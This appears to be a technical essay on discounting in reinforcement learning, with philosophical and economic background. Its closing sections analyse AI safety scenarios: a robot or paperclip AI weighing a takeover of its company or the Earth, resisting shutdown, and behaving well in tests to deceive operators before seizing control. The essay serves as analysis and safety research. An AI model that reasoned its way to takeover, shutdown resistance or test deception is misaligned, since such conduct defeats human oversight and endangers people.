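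Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, give the general form of the dilemma. They call a theory of value reckless if, for any sure payoff and any positive probability, some finite payoff at that probability would be better. Replacing "probability" with "weight" gives the claim that every delay has a finite break-even ratio. In their main example, a person on their deathbed holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years at 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the ticket is worth 10^50,000 years and has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

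The example also works with delays in place of risks. Imagine that an ideal maximizer with γ = 0.999 can have a prize of 1 now, 10 at the next step, 100 at the step after that, and so on. The prize must grow by only 0.1% to justify each further step of delay, and it grows tenfold, so the agent will agree to all 50,000 postponements and wait for 50 times its effective horizon. If γ reflects impatience, the agent will probably collect the prize, unlike the person on their deathbed. But if γ is the chance of surviving each step, the agent will almost certainly die before collecting it, just as that person will.

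Beckstead and Thomas show that a theory can avoid recklessness only by being timid or by giving up transitivity. A timid theory passes up arbitrarily large gains to avoid a tiny extra risk. Without transitivity, one option can beat a second, and the second a third, without the first beating the third. For anyone who ranks options by expected value, timidity means putting an upper limit on how valuable a payoff can be. They think this has serious drawbacks, including extreme risk aversion and making choices depend on events far away in space and time that nobody can affect.

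Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* treats such consequences as worse than accepting the long shots, which is usually called fanaticism. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends one of the arguments from more recent objections. According to a *Summary* of *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, Tarsney takes a middle position on which a person's preferences may be incomplete and therefore neither fanatical nor opposed to fanaticism. Another response is to ignore sufficiently small probabilities altogether. The essay *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a solution of this kind, and presents the problem as one that designers must solve before an AI system that uses expected utility will behave reasonably. For delays, the counterpart of ignoring small probabilities is a hard cutoff.

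The philosophers disagree about what one ought to prefer, but an ideal maximizer of discounted reward will be reckless by construction unless its rewards have a limit.

### Lives centuries apart

The same arithmetic has a long history in public policy, where governments often reduce the weight of future costs and benefits by a yearly percentage called the social discount rate. The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit objected that at 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. (With yearly compounding, the ratio at 400 years is nearer 285 million and passes a billion after about 425 years, but this doesn't weaken the objection.) In the terms used here, 5% a year is a γ of about 0.952, the effective horizon is 21 years, and ten times as many deaths carry the same weight if they occur 47 years later.

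Cowen and Parfit accepted that predictions about the far future are less reliable, and that a doubtful prediction should get less weight. For example, a radiation leak in 400 years might kill far fewer people than one next year, because someone might have found a countermeasure by then. But they denied that a prediction that turns out to be correct should be discounted merely because it concerns a later date. Of the two sources of γ, survival and impatience, they would therefore keep only survival, which reflects a real chance that the harm will not happen.

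They meant the example to show that discounting ignores too much, but it also shows that a large enough distant loss still counts. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a catastrophe that killed eight billion people 400 years from now would count for about as much as 28 deaths next year. A government that used this rate consistently would still pay a good deal to prevent it.

### When patience favours the sooner reward

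In all these cases, a higher γ makes the agent more willing to wait, because the sacrifice comes before the gain. The effect can reverse when a loss follows the gain. Samiei and colleagues give the simplest example, a second fork where the left branch yields 10 immediately and the right branch yields 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is above 10 only when γ is between 0.28 and 0.72.

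| γ | Left branch | Right branch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 8 | Left |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | Right |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | Left |

At γ = 0.2 the agent takes the 10 because the 50 carries too little weight. At γ = 0.9 it also takes the 10, this time because the later loss of 50 carries nearly as much weight as the gain. Only a moderately patient agent takes the 50, because it gives the gain enough weight to beat the 10 and the later loss too little weight to deter it. A designer who saw the agent turn left at γ = 0.9 and lowered γ to 0.5 for extra caution would make it turn right, toward the 50.

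Descartes' rule of signs shows when such reversals can happen. If we subtract one stream of rewards from the other at each step, the number of values of γ at which the agent switches is at most the number of times the difference changes sign. When the choice is between an immediate reward and a single later prize, the sign changes once, so there is one threshold and more patience can only favor the prize. In the second fork, the differences are −10, +50 and −50, so the sign changes twice, and there are two thresholds.

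*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites a related bound for infinite reward streams. In an environment with n states, the ranking of two courses of action can reverse at most 2n + 1 times as γ varies. Any finite environment therefore has some positive γ below which an ideal maximizer's choices stop changing. This threshold depends on the rewards. In the jackpot fork it was 0.47, and a jackpot 16 times larger would halve it.

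Turner and colleagues also prove that changing the rewards can fully compensate for a change in γ. Given a reward function and a γ between 0 and 1, they show how to construct, for any other γ in that range, a new reward function with exactly the same optimal policies. The new reward for each state is the state's long-run value at the old γ, minus the new γ times the value of the best state that can follow. In the jackpot fork, with an old γ of 0.9 and a new one of 0.1, this gives the agent a reward of about 117 for its first step towards the jackpot, compared with 10 for the left branch. The agent therefore still heads for the jackpot, even though its effective horizon is now barely more than one step.

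## When a bound on rewards gives a real cutoff

If nothing limits the size of a reward, a large enough one can decide an ideal maximizer's choice from any distance. But many reward signals are bounded. Suppose every reward lies in a range of width R, such as 0 to 1, where R is 1. Two possible futures then differ most when one gives the highest reward at every step and the other gives the lowest. The later these futures begin, the less this difference is worth now, and at some delay it becomes too small to change a given choice.

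### Proof of the cutoff

At any one step, the rewards from two plans differ by at most R, and the discount weight reduces a difference at step t to at most γᵗR. The differences from step H onwards therefore add up to at most

γᴴR + γᴴ⁺¹R + γᴴ⁺²R + … = γᴴR/(1−γ).

Let one plan lead another by δ in discounted reward over the first H steps. If δ is larger than γᴴR/(1−γ), no rewards from step H onwards can overturn the lead. Solving for H gives

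H > ln(R/(δ(1−γ)))/ln(1/γ).

With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the cutoff is about 687 steps for a gap of 0.1 and 1,146 steps for a gap of 0.001. The formula is the exact form of Kearns and Singh's horizon time, with the decision gap replacing the permitted error. It also shows how far away the largest prize allowed by the bound can be and still change the decision. That prize is an extra R at every step forever, worth R/(1−γ) when it starts.

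| R/δ | Cutoff at γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 22 | 458 | 6,904 |
| 10 | 4 | 44 | 687 | 9,206 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 87 | 1,146 | 13,809 |
| 1 million | 21 | 153 | 1,833 | 20,713 |

At γ = 0.99, the warehouse robot's conveyor project meant sacrificing one parcel in 10,000 for 1,000 steps, and it needed a later reward of 3.3 per step to be worthwhile. If rewards always lie between 0 and 2, everything after step 1,000 can change the return by at most 0.0086. That is less than the sacrifice of about 0.01, so the robot never starts the project.

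### Near-ties

The cutoff depends on δ, so it varies from one choice to another, even for the same agent. At γ = 0.99, each tenfold fall in the gap moves the cutoff 229 steps further away, and the gap can be arbitrarily small. If the robot can build its conveyor by leaving only one parcel in 100,000 unshelved, the sacrifice is worth 0.001. A later reward of 1.24 per step, well within the bound, then justifies the project.

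At an exact tie, as with the two plans that were identical for their first 500 steps, δ is zero and no value of H satisfies the formula. Even a loss of 0.01 per step that begins at step 5,000 then decides the choice at any γ above 0, although its present value at γ = 0.99 is only 1.5 × 10⁻²².

Rounding might hide the difference on a computer. Standard 64-bit arithmetic stores a number near 100 to within about 10⁻¹⁴, so if a program compares whole returns of that size, it will miss any difference that first appears after roughly 3,600 steps. This is a limit of the calculation, and a program that subtracts the shared rewards first would avoid it.

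Allowing only whole-number rewards rules out near-ties if rewards are certain, because any two different rewards are at least 1 apart. If rewards are uncertain, the agent compares averages, which can still be very close. For example, a 50% chance of a reward of 1 differs from a 50.001% chance by only 0.00001. Whole numbers also make exact ties more common.

### How low γ must be for the present to settle a choice

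A designer may want the immediate reward alone to settle a choice. If one action leads by δ in immediate reward, later rewards begin at step 1 and can change the comparison by at most γR/(1−γ). This is smaller than δ when γR < δ(1−γ), which rearranges to

γ < δ/(δ + R).

Equivalently, the effective horizon must be shorter than 1 + δ/R steps. Since two immediate rewards cannot differ by more than R, the threshold on γ is never above 0.5. With R = 1, the threshold is 0.5 when the immediate rewards differ by 1, about 0.09 when they differ by 0.1, and about 0.001 when they differ by 0.001. At γ = 0.9, which is heavy discounting for most reinforcement learning, any immediate lead can be overturned by some possible future.

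The threshold is this strict because it covers a future in which the top reward starts on the next step and never stops. Most choices are less extreme. In the fork between 10 now and a jackpot of 200 four steps later, δ is 10 and R is 200, so the formula gives 0.048. But the agent gives up the jackpot at any γ below 0.47, because the jackpot comes only once and takes four steps to arrive.

### The "dictatorship of the present"

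Economists know the bounded case through a criticism of discounting. *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (Chichilnisky, 1996) asks how a society should rank infinite streams of utility, where each generation's well-being is one number. The paper requires that neither the present nor the distant future dictate the ranking. A ranking is a "dictatorship of the present" if, whenever it places stream A strictly above stream B, there is some generation N after which both streams can be changed in any way and A will still rank strictly above B.

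Chichilnisky proves that every discounted sum is a dictatorship of this kind. Utilities in the paper lie between 0 and 1, so for any lead there is a generation after which all the remaining discounted utility adds up to less than the lead. This is the cutoff above with R = 1, except that N can be slightly later. The definition takes A's lead over the complete streams and then replaces both endings. A can lose an advantage in the old endings and also be worse in the new ones, so its lead can shrink by up to twice the discounted utility remaining after N. Allowing for this adds one half-life to N, so for a lead of 0.1 at γ = 0.99, N is about 756 instead of 687.

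N depends on which two streams one compares, and it can be arbitrarily late when the streams are nearly tied. So the theorem does not imply that generations after some fixed date have no weight, as they would under a hard cutoff.

The result depends on the bound on utility, as a footnote in the paper notes. Without the bound the result reverses, because for any N a large enough utility in the next generation puts B ahead. Chichilnisky (1997), in *What Is Sustainable Development?*, defends the bound with an argument from the economist Kenneth Arrow. If utilities had no limit, some streams would have arbitrarily large welfare values, which conflicts with standard assumptions about continuous preferences. This is a reason to choose a bounded scale when constructing a measure of welfare, but it does not show that any particular reward signal has a limit.

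The 1996 paper illustrates the problem with an economy that cannot function without trees. Unless the first generations cut fewer of them, the forest eventually dies and utility falls to zero permanently. For every discount factor, some version of this story makes it optimal to let the forest die. Suppose that saving the forest reduces utility by 0.01 for each of the first 100 generations, and that utility is otherwise 1. At γ = 0.99, the discounted total of these reductions is 0.63. The discounted total of losing all utility from generation 504 onwards is slightly less, so a maximizer of discounted utility saves the forest only if the collapse would come before generation 504.

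Chichilnisky's remedy adds to the discounted sum a second term that depends only on the level utility approaches in the long run. This term gives a permanent change in that level the same weight however late the change begins, so there is no cutoff for any lead smaller than that weight.

### What a short planning horizon costs

A bound on rewards also limits how much an agent can lose by planning with a γ below the designer's evaluation discount factor, γ_eval. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and Rmax. Jiang and colleagues proved that an agent with a perfect model loses at most

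(γ_eval − γ)Rmax/((1−γ_eval)(1−γ)).

This is Rmax times the difference between the two effective horizons. If the agent plans with a discount factor of 0.9 and the designer scores it with 0.99, the horizons are 10 and 100, so the result is 90·Rmax.

The proof compares the agent's plan with the designer's plan, which is the best one by the designer's standard. At γ = 0.9, the agent's plan is at least as good. Raising γ to 0.99 increases the weight of every later reward. This adds at most 90·Rmax to the return of the designer's plan, and it cannot lower the return of the agent's plan because no reward is negative. The designer's plan can therefore be ahead by at most 90·Rmax.

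No return at γ = 0.99 can exceed 100·Rmax, so this guarantee permits an almost total loss. A simple example comes close to one. Plan A gives a reward of 1 on each of the first seven steps and 0 afterwards, while plan B gives 0 on the first seven steps and 1 on every later step. An agent with γ = 0.9 values plan A at 5.2 and plan B at 4.8, so it takes plan A. At the designer's γ = 0.99, plan A is worth 6.8 and plan B 93.2.

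Typical problems are much more forgiving. In one of the random problems that Jiang and colleagues plotted, with average rewards between 0 and 1, the loss stayed below about 5 even at γ = 0, where the bound allows 99. A 2016 follow-up by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, looked for features of a problem that limit the loss. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a task with states, actions and rewards.)

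Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, restate one of the follow-up's bounds, which uses two such features. The first, written here as v, is the difference in value between the best and worst states to start from, for an agent that plans with the lower γ. The second, a, is the largest share of probability that a change of action can move from some next states to others. The loss is at most

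a·v·(γ_eval − γ)/((1−γ_eval)(1 − γ_eval(1−a))).

Lefebvre and Durand take γ_eval to be the discount factor above which the best policy no longer changes. If actions have no influence on the next state, a is 0 and planning with γ = 0 loses nothing. Lefebvre and Durand give the example of a recommender system whose current suggestions do not affect how later ones turn out. If actions fully control the next state and v is as large as possible, the formula reduces to the earlier bound. With a = 0.01 and v = 1, an agent that plans with γ = 0.9 instead of 0.99 loses at most 4.5, compared with at most 90 in the general case.

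All this assumes an accurate model. When a planner has to estimate its model from data, Jiang and colleagues add a second term for the resulting errors, which contains the square of the effective horizon and shrinks as the data grow. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 adds up to 90·Rmax to the first term but reduces the squared horizon in the second from 10,000 to 100. With little data, the second term can fall by more than the first rises, which explains why a lower γ scored better in their experiments. The best planning γ averaged roughly 0.4 to 0.65 when the planner had seen 5 to 50 short runs of each problem.

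They found the same pattern in a planner that had an accurate simulator but could run it only a limited number of times. An intermediate search depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated runs rose from 5,000 to 100,000. Noisy sensors can also favor a shorter horizon. Lefebvre and Durand trained controllers to balance a pole on a moving cart, using values of γ from 0 to 0.98. With clean sensor readings, 0.98 worked best. With moderate noise, some lower values did better, and with heavy noise, none of the controllers learned the task.

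### Rewards that grow

The cutoff proof assumes that the range of rewards is fixed. If the range instead grows by a factor of g per step, it is Rgᵗ at step t and R(γg)ᵗ after discounting, so the earlier formulas hold with γg in place of γ. At γ = 0.99, growth of 0.5% per step (g = 1.005) moves the cutoff for a gap of 0.1 from 687 steps to 1,499. When γg reaches 1, the discounted sum can become infinite and there is no cutoff.

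If γg is above 1, an agent that can harvest a growing stock only once has no best plan. Waiting one more step before harvesting is always better, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. A ceiling on the stock ensures that a best plan exists, although the harvest may still come late. If the stock grows by 2% per step and stops growing at 1,000 times its original size, an agent with γ = 0.99 harvests after 349 steps, about three and a half times its effective horizon.

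In 1957 the economist David Durand described the same difficulty in pricing shares. *The St. Petersburg Paradox and Capital Asset Pricing* (Eisdorfer and Giaccotto, 2014) sets out the argument. In the standard model, a share is worth the discounted sum of its future dividends. If dividends grow at a constant rate, this sum equals next year's dividend divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate. At a discount rate of 7%, a share that will pay $1 next year is worth $20 if dividends grow by 2% a year, $50 at 5% and $100 at 6%. If they grow by 7% or more, its value is infinite. With growth of 6%, dividends more than 50 years away make up 63% of the share's value, compared with 3% if there is no growth.

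Durand compared such a share to the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if heads comes on the first toss and doubles with each additional toss. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected payoff, so the expected payoff is infinite, but hardly anyone would pay more than a few dollars to play. Durand treated the share as a game in which a coin stops the dividends with a fixed probability each year. The chance that they continue serves as γ, as in the survival reading of discounting. In the original game, the chance of continuing is one half and the prize grows by a factor of 2, so γg is exactly 1.

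A limit on the prize makes the game's expected value finite. If the bank can pay at most 2³⁰ dollars (about a billion), the game is worth $31. Diminishing returns alone don't guarantee a finite value, because for any utility function without an upper limit, some faster-growing series of prizes makes the expected utility infinite again.

Eisdorfer and Giaccotto avoid infinite prices differently, by assuming that a company's growth rate drifts back towards a long-run average as competitors arrive. The price is then finite if the long-run rate is low enough, however fast the company is growing now. Similarly, for an ideal maximizer of discounted reward, a temporary burst of growth only postpones the cutoff, while permanent growth at or above the discount rate removes it.

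### Reward clipping

Rewards stored on a computer are always bounded, because every number format has a largest value. Any agent that receives its reward from a computer therefore has a cutoff, but it may be too distant to be useful. The largest number in the common 32-bit floating-point format is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If rewards can range from 0 to that figure, the cutoff for a gap of 0.1 is about 9,500 steps at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9 it is 886 steps, nearly 90 times the effective horizon.

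Designers often impose a much tighter limit by clipping rewards, which replaces any reward above a ceiling with the ceiling and any reward below a floor with the floor. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind used a cruder version in their 2013 system for playing Atari video games. They changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, and left zeros unchanged, because scores vary widely from game to game. With rewards between −1 and 1, R is 2, and the cutoff for a gap of 0.1 at γ = 0.99 is 756 steps.

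Clipping limits the reward at each step, but not the number of steps a prize can be spread over. If the ceiling is 1, a single reward of 50 is cut to 1, but 50 consecutive rewards of 1 are unchanged. At γ = 0.99, their total discounted value is 39.5 when the first one arrives. An agent that can influence how a prize arrives will therefore do better to have it spread over many steps.

The cutoff depends on R/δ, the ratio of the reward range to the gap between options. Dividing every reward by a million shrinks R and δ by the same factor and leaves every choice unchanged. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and two options differ by a millionth, the cutoff at γ = 0.99 is 1,833 steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1,000 and the options differ by 100, the cutoff at the same γ is only 687 steps.

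Ordinary clipping lowers this ratio when it caps extreme rewards and leaves the small differences between everyday ones intact. The Atari version can also enlarge small gaps, since it raises a reward of 0.01 to 1. But it erases the difference between rewards of 10 and 1,000, because both become 1. An agent choosing between them then gets the same immediate reward either way, so its choice depends on later rewards.

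## How speed and uncertainty shorten the distance

A bound on rewards limits how large a prize can be, while the break-even ratio γ^(−t) depends on the delay t. The calculations so far took t as fixed and known, but an agent can often reach a prize sooner by working faster, and it rarely knows exactly how long the work will take. Because t is an exponent, modest changes in it have large effects on the ratio.

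### Steps and clock time

*Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) distinguishes algorithmic time, which counts decisions, from physical time. A robot with γ = 0.99 that makes 10 decisions per second has an effective horizon of 10 seconds. If an engineer speeds it up to 50 decisions per second without changing γ, the horizon falls to 2 seconds.

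To keep the same weights in clock time, the engineer has to convert γ:

new γ = (old γ)^(new step length / old step length).

The faster robot's discount factor per step is 0.99^(1/5), or about 0.998. Holme and colleagues use a simpler rule for their engine controllers, which comes close to the exact conversion when steps are short. For their longest steps, the rule gives a discount factor of 0.2, whereas an exact conversion from their shortest steps gives 0.44.

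The conversion preserves an ideal maximizer's preferences, but learning is still harder with shorter steps. Each action now lasts a fifth as long, so one bad choice does less damage and the decision gap between actions shrinks. Tallec and colleagues found that standard methods that learn a value for each action fail when steps become very short, even with a converted γ, because errors in the value estimates become much larger than the gaps.

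The definition of a step matters even more for agents built on language models, which produce text in small pieces called tokens. A designer could count each token as a step, or each call to an outside tool such as a search engine, or each completed task. Suppose an agent produces 50 tokens per second, calls a tool every 30 seconds and finishes a task every hour. With γ = 0.99 per step, the three definitions give:

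| One step is | Effective horizon | Break-even ratio for a prize one hour away |
|---|---|---|
| a token | 2 seconds | about 10⁷⁸⁶ |
| a tool call | 50 minutes | 3.3 |
| a whole task | 100 hours | 1.01 |

In the usual formulation, surveyed in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), each token is an action and γ is 1, so the length of a step doesn't affect the weight of later rewards. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a step in two ways when training agents for tasks such as shopping on a simulated website, with γ = 1 per token and γ = 0.95 per turn, where a turn is one complete response. A longer response therefore adds no discount, but each additional turn reduces the weight of later rewards by 5%.

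Counting turns also leaves out the time an agent spends waiting. An ideal maximizer that discounts per turn would rather start one job that runs all day than make two one-second tool calls, if both lead to the same reward. A designer who wants it to discount by elapsed time has to make γ depend on how long each step lasts.

### The value of speed

At γ = 0.99, reaching a prize in 500 steps instead of 1,000 cuts the break-even ratio from about 23,000 to 152. A prize of 1,000 is therefore worth pursuing only on the faster route. A better tool that shortens the route can make a distant prize worth pursuing even if γ and the rewards stay the same.

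If the prize is certain and nothing else is at stake, an ideal maximizer takes the quickest route at any γ strictly between 0 and 1. The value of γ determines how much it will sacrifice for speed. At γ = 0.99, it would accept either a prize less than 1% as large or a 99% chance of getting nothing to finish 500 steps sooner. At γ = 0.9, it would accept the same terms to save only 48 steps.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) studies this trade-off in tasks that end with a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. It proves that when γ is close enough to 1, the best policy has the highest chance of success and, among policies that tie on this, the shortest successful runs. A lower γ can favor haste over success. In a version of the paper's example, a careful policy always succeeds, after two steps with probability 0.9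 and after three with probability 0.1. A hasty policy finishes after one step but succeeds only 90% of the time. The careful policy has the higher return only when γ is above 0.908.

Ayoub and colleagues then trained language models on mathematics problems and multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ for every token of reasoning. On a set of grade-school problems, one model's average response fell from 218 tokens to 170 while its accuracy stayed at 91%. They had chosen the γ that gave the shortest responses without lowering accuracy in training, so the steady accuracy partly reflects that selection. When they varied γ for a smaller model, lower values reliably shortened its responses but could make it less accurate.

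*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar drawback. With a lower γ on the reward for correct answers, a model changed approach more often and quickly abandoned lines of reasoning that did not seem to lead directly to an answer. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes letting the user control the trade-off. A developer would train one model with several discount factors and pair each with an instruction, from "Work as quickly as possible" for a low γ to "Take as much time as needed" for a high one.

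### Uncertain delays

Suppose the agent expects a prize after 1,000 steps but sees a 1% chance that it will arrive after only 50. The mean delay is 990.5 steps, barely less than 1,000. At γ = 0.99, a prize that certainly arrives after the mean delay has a weight of 0.0000475. The correct weight is the average over the two cases:

0.99 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ + 0.01 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.0061.

This is 128 times as large, and more than 99% of it comes from the unlikely early arrival. The break-even ratio falls from about 21,000 to 164, the same as if the prize were certain to arrive after 508 steps.

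When the delay is uncertain and γ is strictly between 0 and 1, the average of γᵗ exceeds γ raised to the average delay. This is because the curve of γᵗ flattens as t grows, so arriving some number of steps early adds more weight than arriving equally late removes. *Time Lotteries* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of choosing between a prize in 10 weeks and the same prize in either 5 or 15 weeks, each equally likely. With a weekly γ of 0.9, the certain date gives a weight of 0.349 and the uncertain one 0.398. An agent that maximizes expected discounted reward therefore prefers the gamble, whatever the prize is.

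Most people do not behave this way. DeJarnette and colleagues gave 197 people five choices between more and less certain payment dates, with real money at stake. One choice was between $15 in two weeks and a gamble with the same mean delay, which paid $15 in one week with probability 0.75 or in five weeks with probability 0.25. Fewer than one person in ten consistently chose the less certain dates. DeJarnette and colleagues show that a model can allow for this caution by applying a further function to the discounted value before averaging. If that function is a logarithm, the agent cares only about the mean delay. If it curves more sharply than a logarithm, the agent prefers a certain date.

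The published version, *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience* (2020), proves that in a very broad class of models even one cautious choice of this kind conflicts with another plausible principle. That principle requires an agent facing a coin toss between two prizes on two dates to prefer pairing the larger prize with the earlier date.

An ideal maximizer of discounted reward will even accept a much longer average delay for a small chance of finishing early. Suppose one project takes exactly 1,000 steps, and another, for the same prize, takes 50 steps with probability 0.01 and 2,020 steps otherwise. The second takes twice as long on average, but at γ = 0.99 its discounted value is 140 times as high. Such a choice depends heavily on the agent's estimate of the chance of finishing early. In the original example, lowering that chance from 1% to 0.1% would raise the break-even ratio from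 164 to about 1,540, and few agents will have enough data to tell those two probabilities apart.

### Uncertainty about the discount rate

The discount rate can be uncertain too. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, considers projects with effects centuries away, such as limiting climate change. Nobody knows what return other investments will earn by then, so the right interest rate for comparing distant benefits with present costs is uncertain. Weitzman shows that one should average the discount weights rather than the possible rates. As the delay grows, the combined rate falls towards the lowest possible rate.

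In the proof, the combined rate at each date is an average of the possible rates, each counted in proportion to its probability times the discount weight it gives that date. Discount weights shrink fastest under high rates, so those rates gradually drop out of the average.

Suppose there is a 99% chance that γ is 0.9 and a 1% chance that it is 0.99. The second possibility contributes almost nothing at first but supplies nearly all the weight at 100 steps:

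| Delay in steps | Share of weight from γ = 0.99 | Break-even ratio | Break-even ratio if γ is certainly 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 10% | 13 | 14 |
| 50 | 54% | 90 | 194 |
| 100 | 99.3% | 271 | 38,000 |
| 200 | over 99.99% | 746 | 1.4 billion |

Averaging the two values of γ gives 0.9009, which would put the break-even ratio at 100 steps near 34,000. The result depends on a low rate persisting if it is the true one. If rates tend to drift very slowly back to a common average, Weitzman expects the argument to hold approximately for some centuries but to fail over millennia.

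The same reasoning applies to an agent that does not know its chance of surviving each step, where γ represents that chance. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) brings into reinforcement learning a 1998 result by Sozou about an unknown hazard rate, the rate at which the process tends to end. If the agent's beliefs about this rate follow an exponential distribution with mean k, its expected chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1+kt), the formula for hyperbolic discounting. With a mean hazard of 0.01 per step, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of 1/11, about 2,000 times its weight when the hazard is known to be 0.01.

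Unlike the person choosing between $100 and $110, an agent that is learning about its hazard rate does not reverse its preferences as time passes. Each step it survives is evidence that the hazard is low, and updating on this evidence leaves the relative weights of all later dates unchanged.

Averaging weights is the wrong method for a designer who does not know which γ a finished agent has. Suppose the designer gives 99% probability to 0.9 and 1% to 0.99, and a prize of 10 lies 100 steps away. Averaging the weights gives a break-even ratio of 271, which suggests that the agent will ignore the prize. But the break-even ratio for γ = 0.99 is only 2.7, so there is a 1% chance that the agent will pursue the prize.

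### Armstrong's time-travelling agent

A small chance of an early reward can outweigh a near-certain late one, and the same might be true of a small chance of a reward in the past. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described such a case in 2015 in *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*. The agent discounts by 10% a year and gives time travel a probability of 0.1%. After about 70 years (more precisely, 66 at γ = 0.9), a unit of utility has roughly 0.1% of the weight it had at the start. A 0.1% chance of returning to the start is then worth as much as carrying on with certainty, and Armstrong concludes that from then on the agent does best to search for a way back. He notes that some proposed designs discount by 90% per second, and an agent with such a design would reach this point after three seconds.

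The plan is consistent over time because the agent wants from the beginning for its later self to search. If its weights also keep rising for dates before it existed, it has reason to start searching immediately, even for a tiny chance of influencing the big bang. Yudkowsky's *Against Discount Rates* reports an earlier version of the argument by Carl Shulman, in which an AI that discounts by 5% a year has an almost unlimited incentive to devote its resources to time travel. Yudkowsky adds that at this rate, saving the philosopher Giordano Bruno from the stake in 1600 would justify burning more than 1.2 billion of the people living in 2008.

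The example works only if rewards are weighted by calendar date, including past dates. The usual return starts at the present step and gives past rewards no weight. If γ applies to each of the agent's own steps, traveling to 1600 gains the agent nothing, because whatever it does on arrival still comes later in that sequence.

Armstrong's repair removes the high weights on the past. At the present moment, the designer changes the agent's utility function so that past values become zero or very small, and compensates the agent in utility for any loss the change causes. The designer repeats this regularly, perhaps continuously. Armstrong concedes that the agent could still create other agents to research time travel and bring extra resources back to the present. A cap on utility at any one moment would reduce what they could gain for it, and the designer could raise that cap for later dates.

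Some commenters doubted that the behavior was a mistake. They argued that time travel, if possible, would be valuable even to an agent that did not discount, because reaching an earlier date would give it more future to influence. Others replied that this is a practical reason to want time travel, whereas the discounting agent values the earlier date for its own sake. Another objection was that the relevant figure is how much an extra hour of searching raises the chance of success, rather than the 0.1%, and that this could be close to zero even if time travel is possible.

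One commenter thought 0.1% was too high by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Someone pointed out in reply that exponential shrinkage would eventually make up the difference, and guessed that 100 orders of magnitude would take an extra 10,000 years. At 10% a year, shrinking by that much takes about 2,200 years.

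## Heavy discounting as a safety measure

Several people have proposed building a heavily discounting AI system in the hope that it would be safe. They reason that a system with a low γ would never find it worthwhile to seize power. We set aside whether training can produce such a system and assume for now that it yields an ideal maximizer of discounted reward.

### The argument

Control over more computers, money and people would help with almost any goal, and an AI system achieves nothing more once its operators have switched it off. It may therefore have a reason to seize power or resist shutdown. But while it spends time and effort copying itself to other machines or hiding its tracks, it gives up reward from its ordinary work. The gain comes later, and only if the system succeeds. A low γ greatly reduces the value of that later gain but barely changes the value of the reward given up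 at the start. If γ is low enough, the gain is worth less than the reward given up, and the system carries on with its work.

Suppose the warehouse robot could take over the company by neglecting its parcels for 1,000 steps, and would then receive a single reward of a million. At γ = 0.999, the missed parcels are worth 632 and the reward about 368,000, so the robot takes over the company. At γ = 0.99, the missed parcels are worth 100 and the reward only 43, so the robot keeps shelving parcels.

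Heavy discounting would work as a safety measure even if the robot's goals were badly wrong. Its designers would only have to choose a suitable discount factor γ, a single number, and would not have to give the robot good values.

### Forum proposals

The idea came up in online discussions of AI risk around 2010. One participant wanted designers to hard-wire a steep discount rate into any AI they built, because people could then control it through market incentives. An impatient machine would spend what it earned instead of investing it, so it would keep needing its employers. A critic replied that a sufficiently powerful machine will achieve its goals whatever its discount rate, so designers should make sure those goals are the right ones. Another worry was that if impatient agents spend while patient ones save, the patient ones will eventually decide almost everything.

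The same participant suggested more narrowly that machines that work for human approval should discount future approval sharply, so that they don't displease people now as part of a long plan to win praise later.

A later proposal expressed the discount rate as a half-life. Its example was an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, a standard case of a harmless-sounding goal that could end in catastrophe. The proposal estimated that taking over the Earth would multiply the AI's output by about 10³⁰, or roughly 2¹⁰⁰, so the AI will leave the world alone if its fastest route to control takes more than 100 half-lives. With a half-life of one second, that is 100 seconds. The proposal was for a prototype, whose half-life the designers would lengthen as they became more confident in it. But the longest takeover that is still worthwhile grows in proportion to the half-life, and with a half-life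 of one week it is about two years.

*Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas*, a forum post by a self-described outsider to the field, proposes using heavy discounting to expose a dangerous AI during testing. A paperclip-making AI that steals resources in a test might gain 10 paperclips before its operators switch it off. If it behaves well, they will trust it, and a week later it can turn the Earth into 6 × 10²⁷ paperclips. A patient AI therefore behaves well, and the test doesn't reveal the danger. But if the AI discounts by 35% per hour, next week's paperclips are worth only 0.00022 of a paperclip now, so it steals the resources during the test and reveals that it is dangerous.

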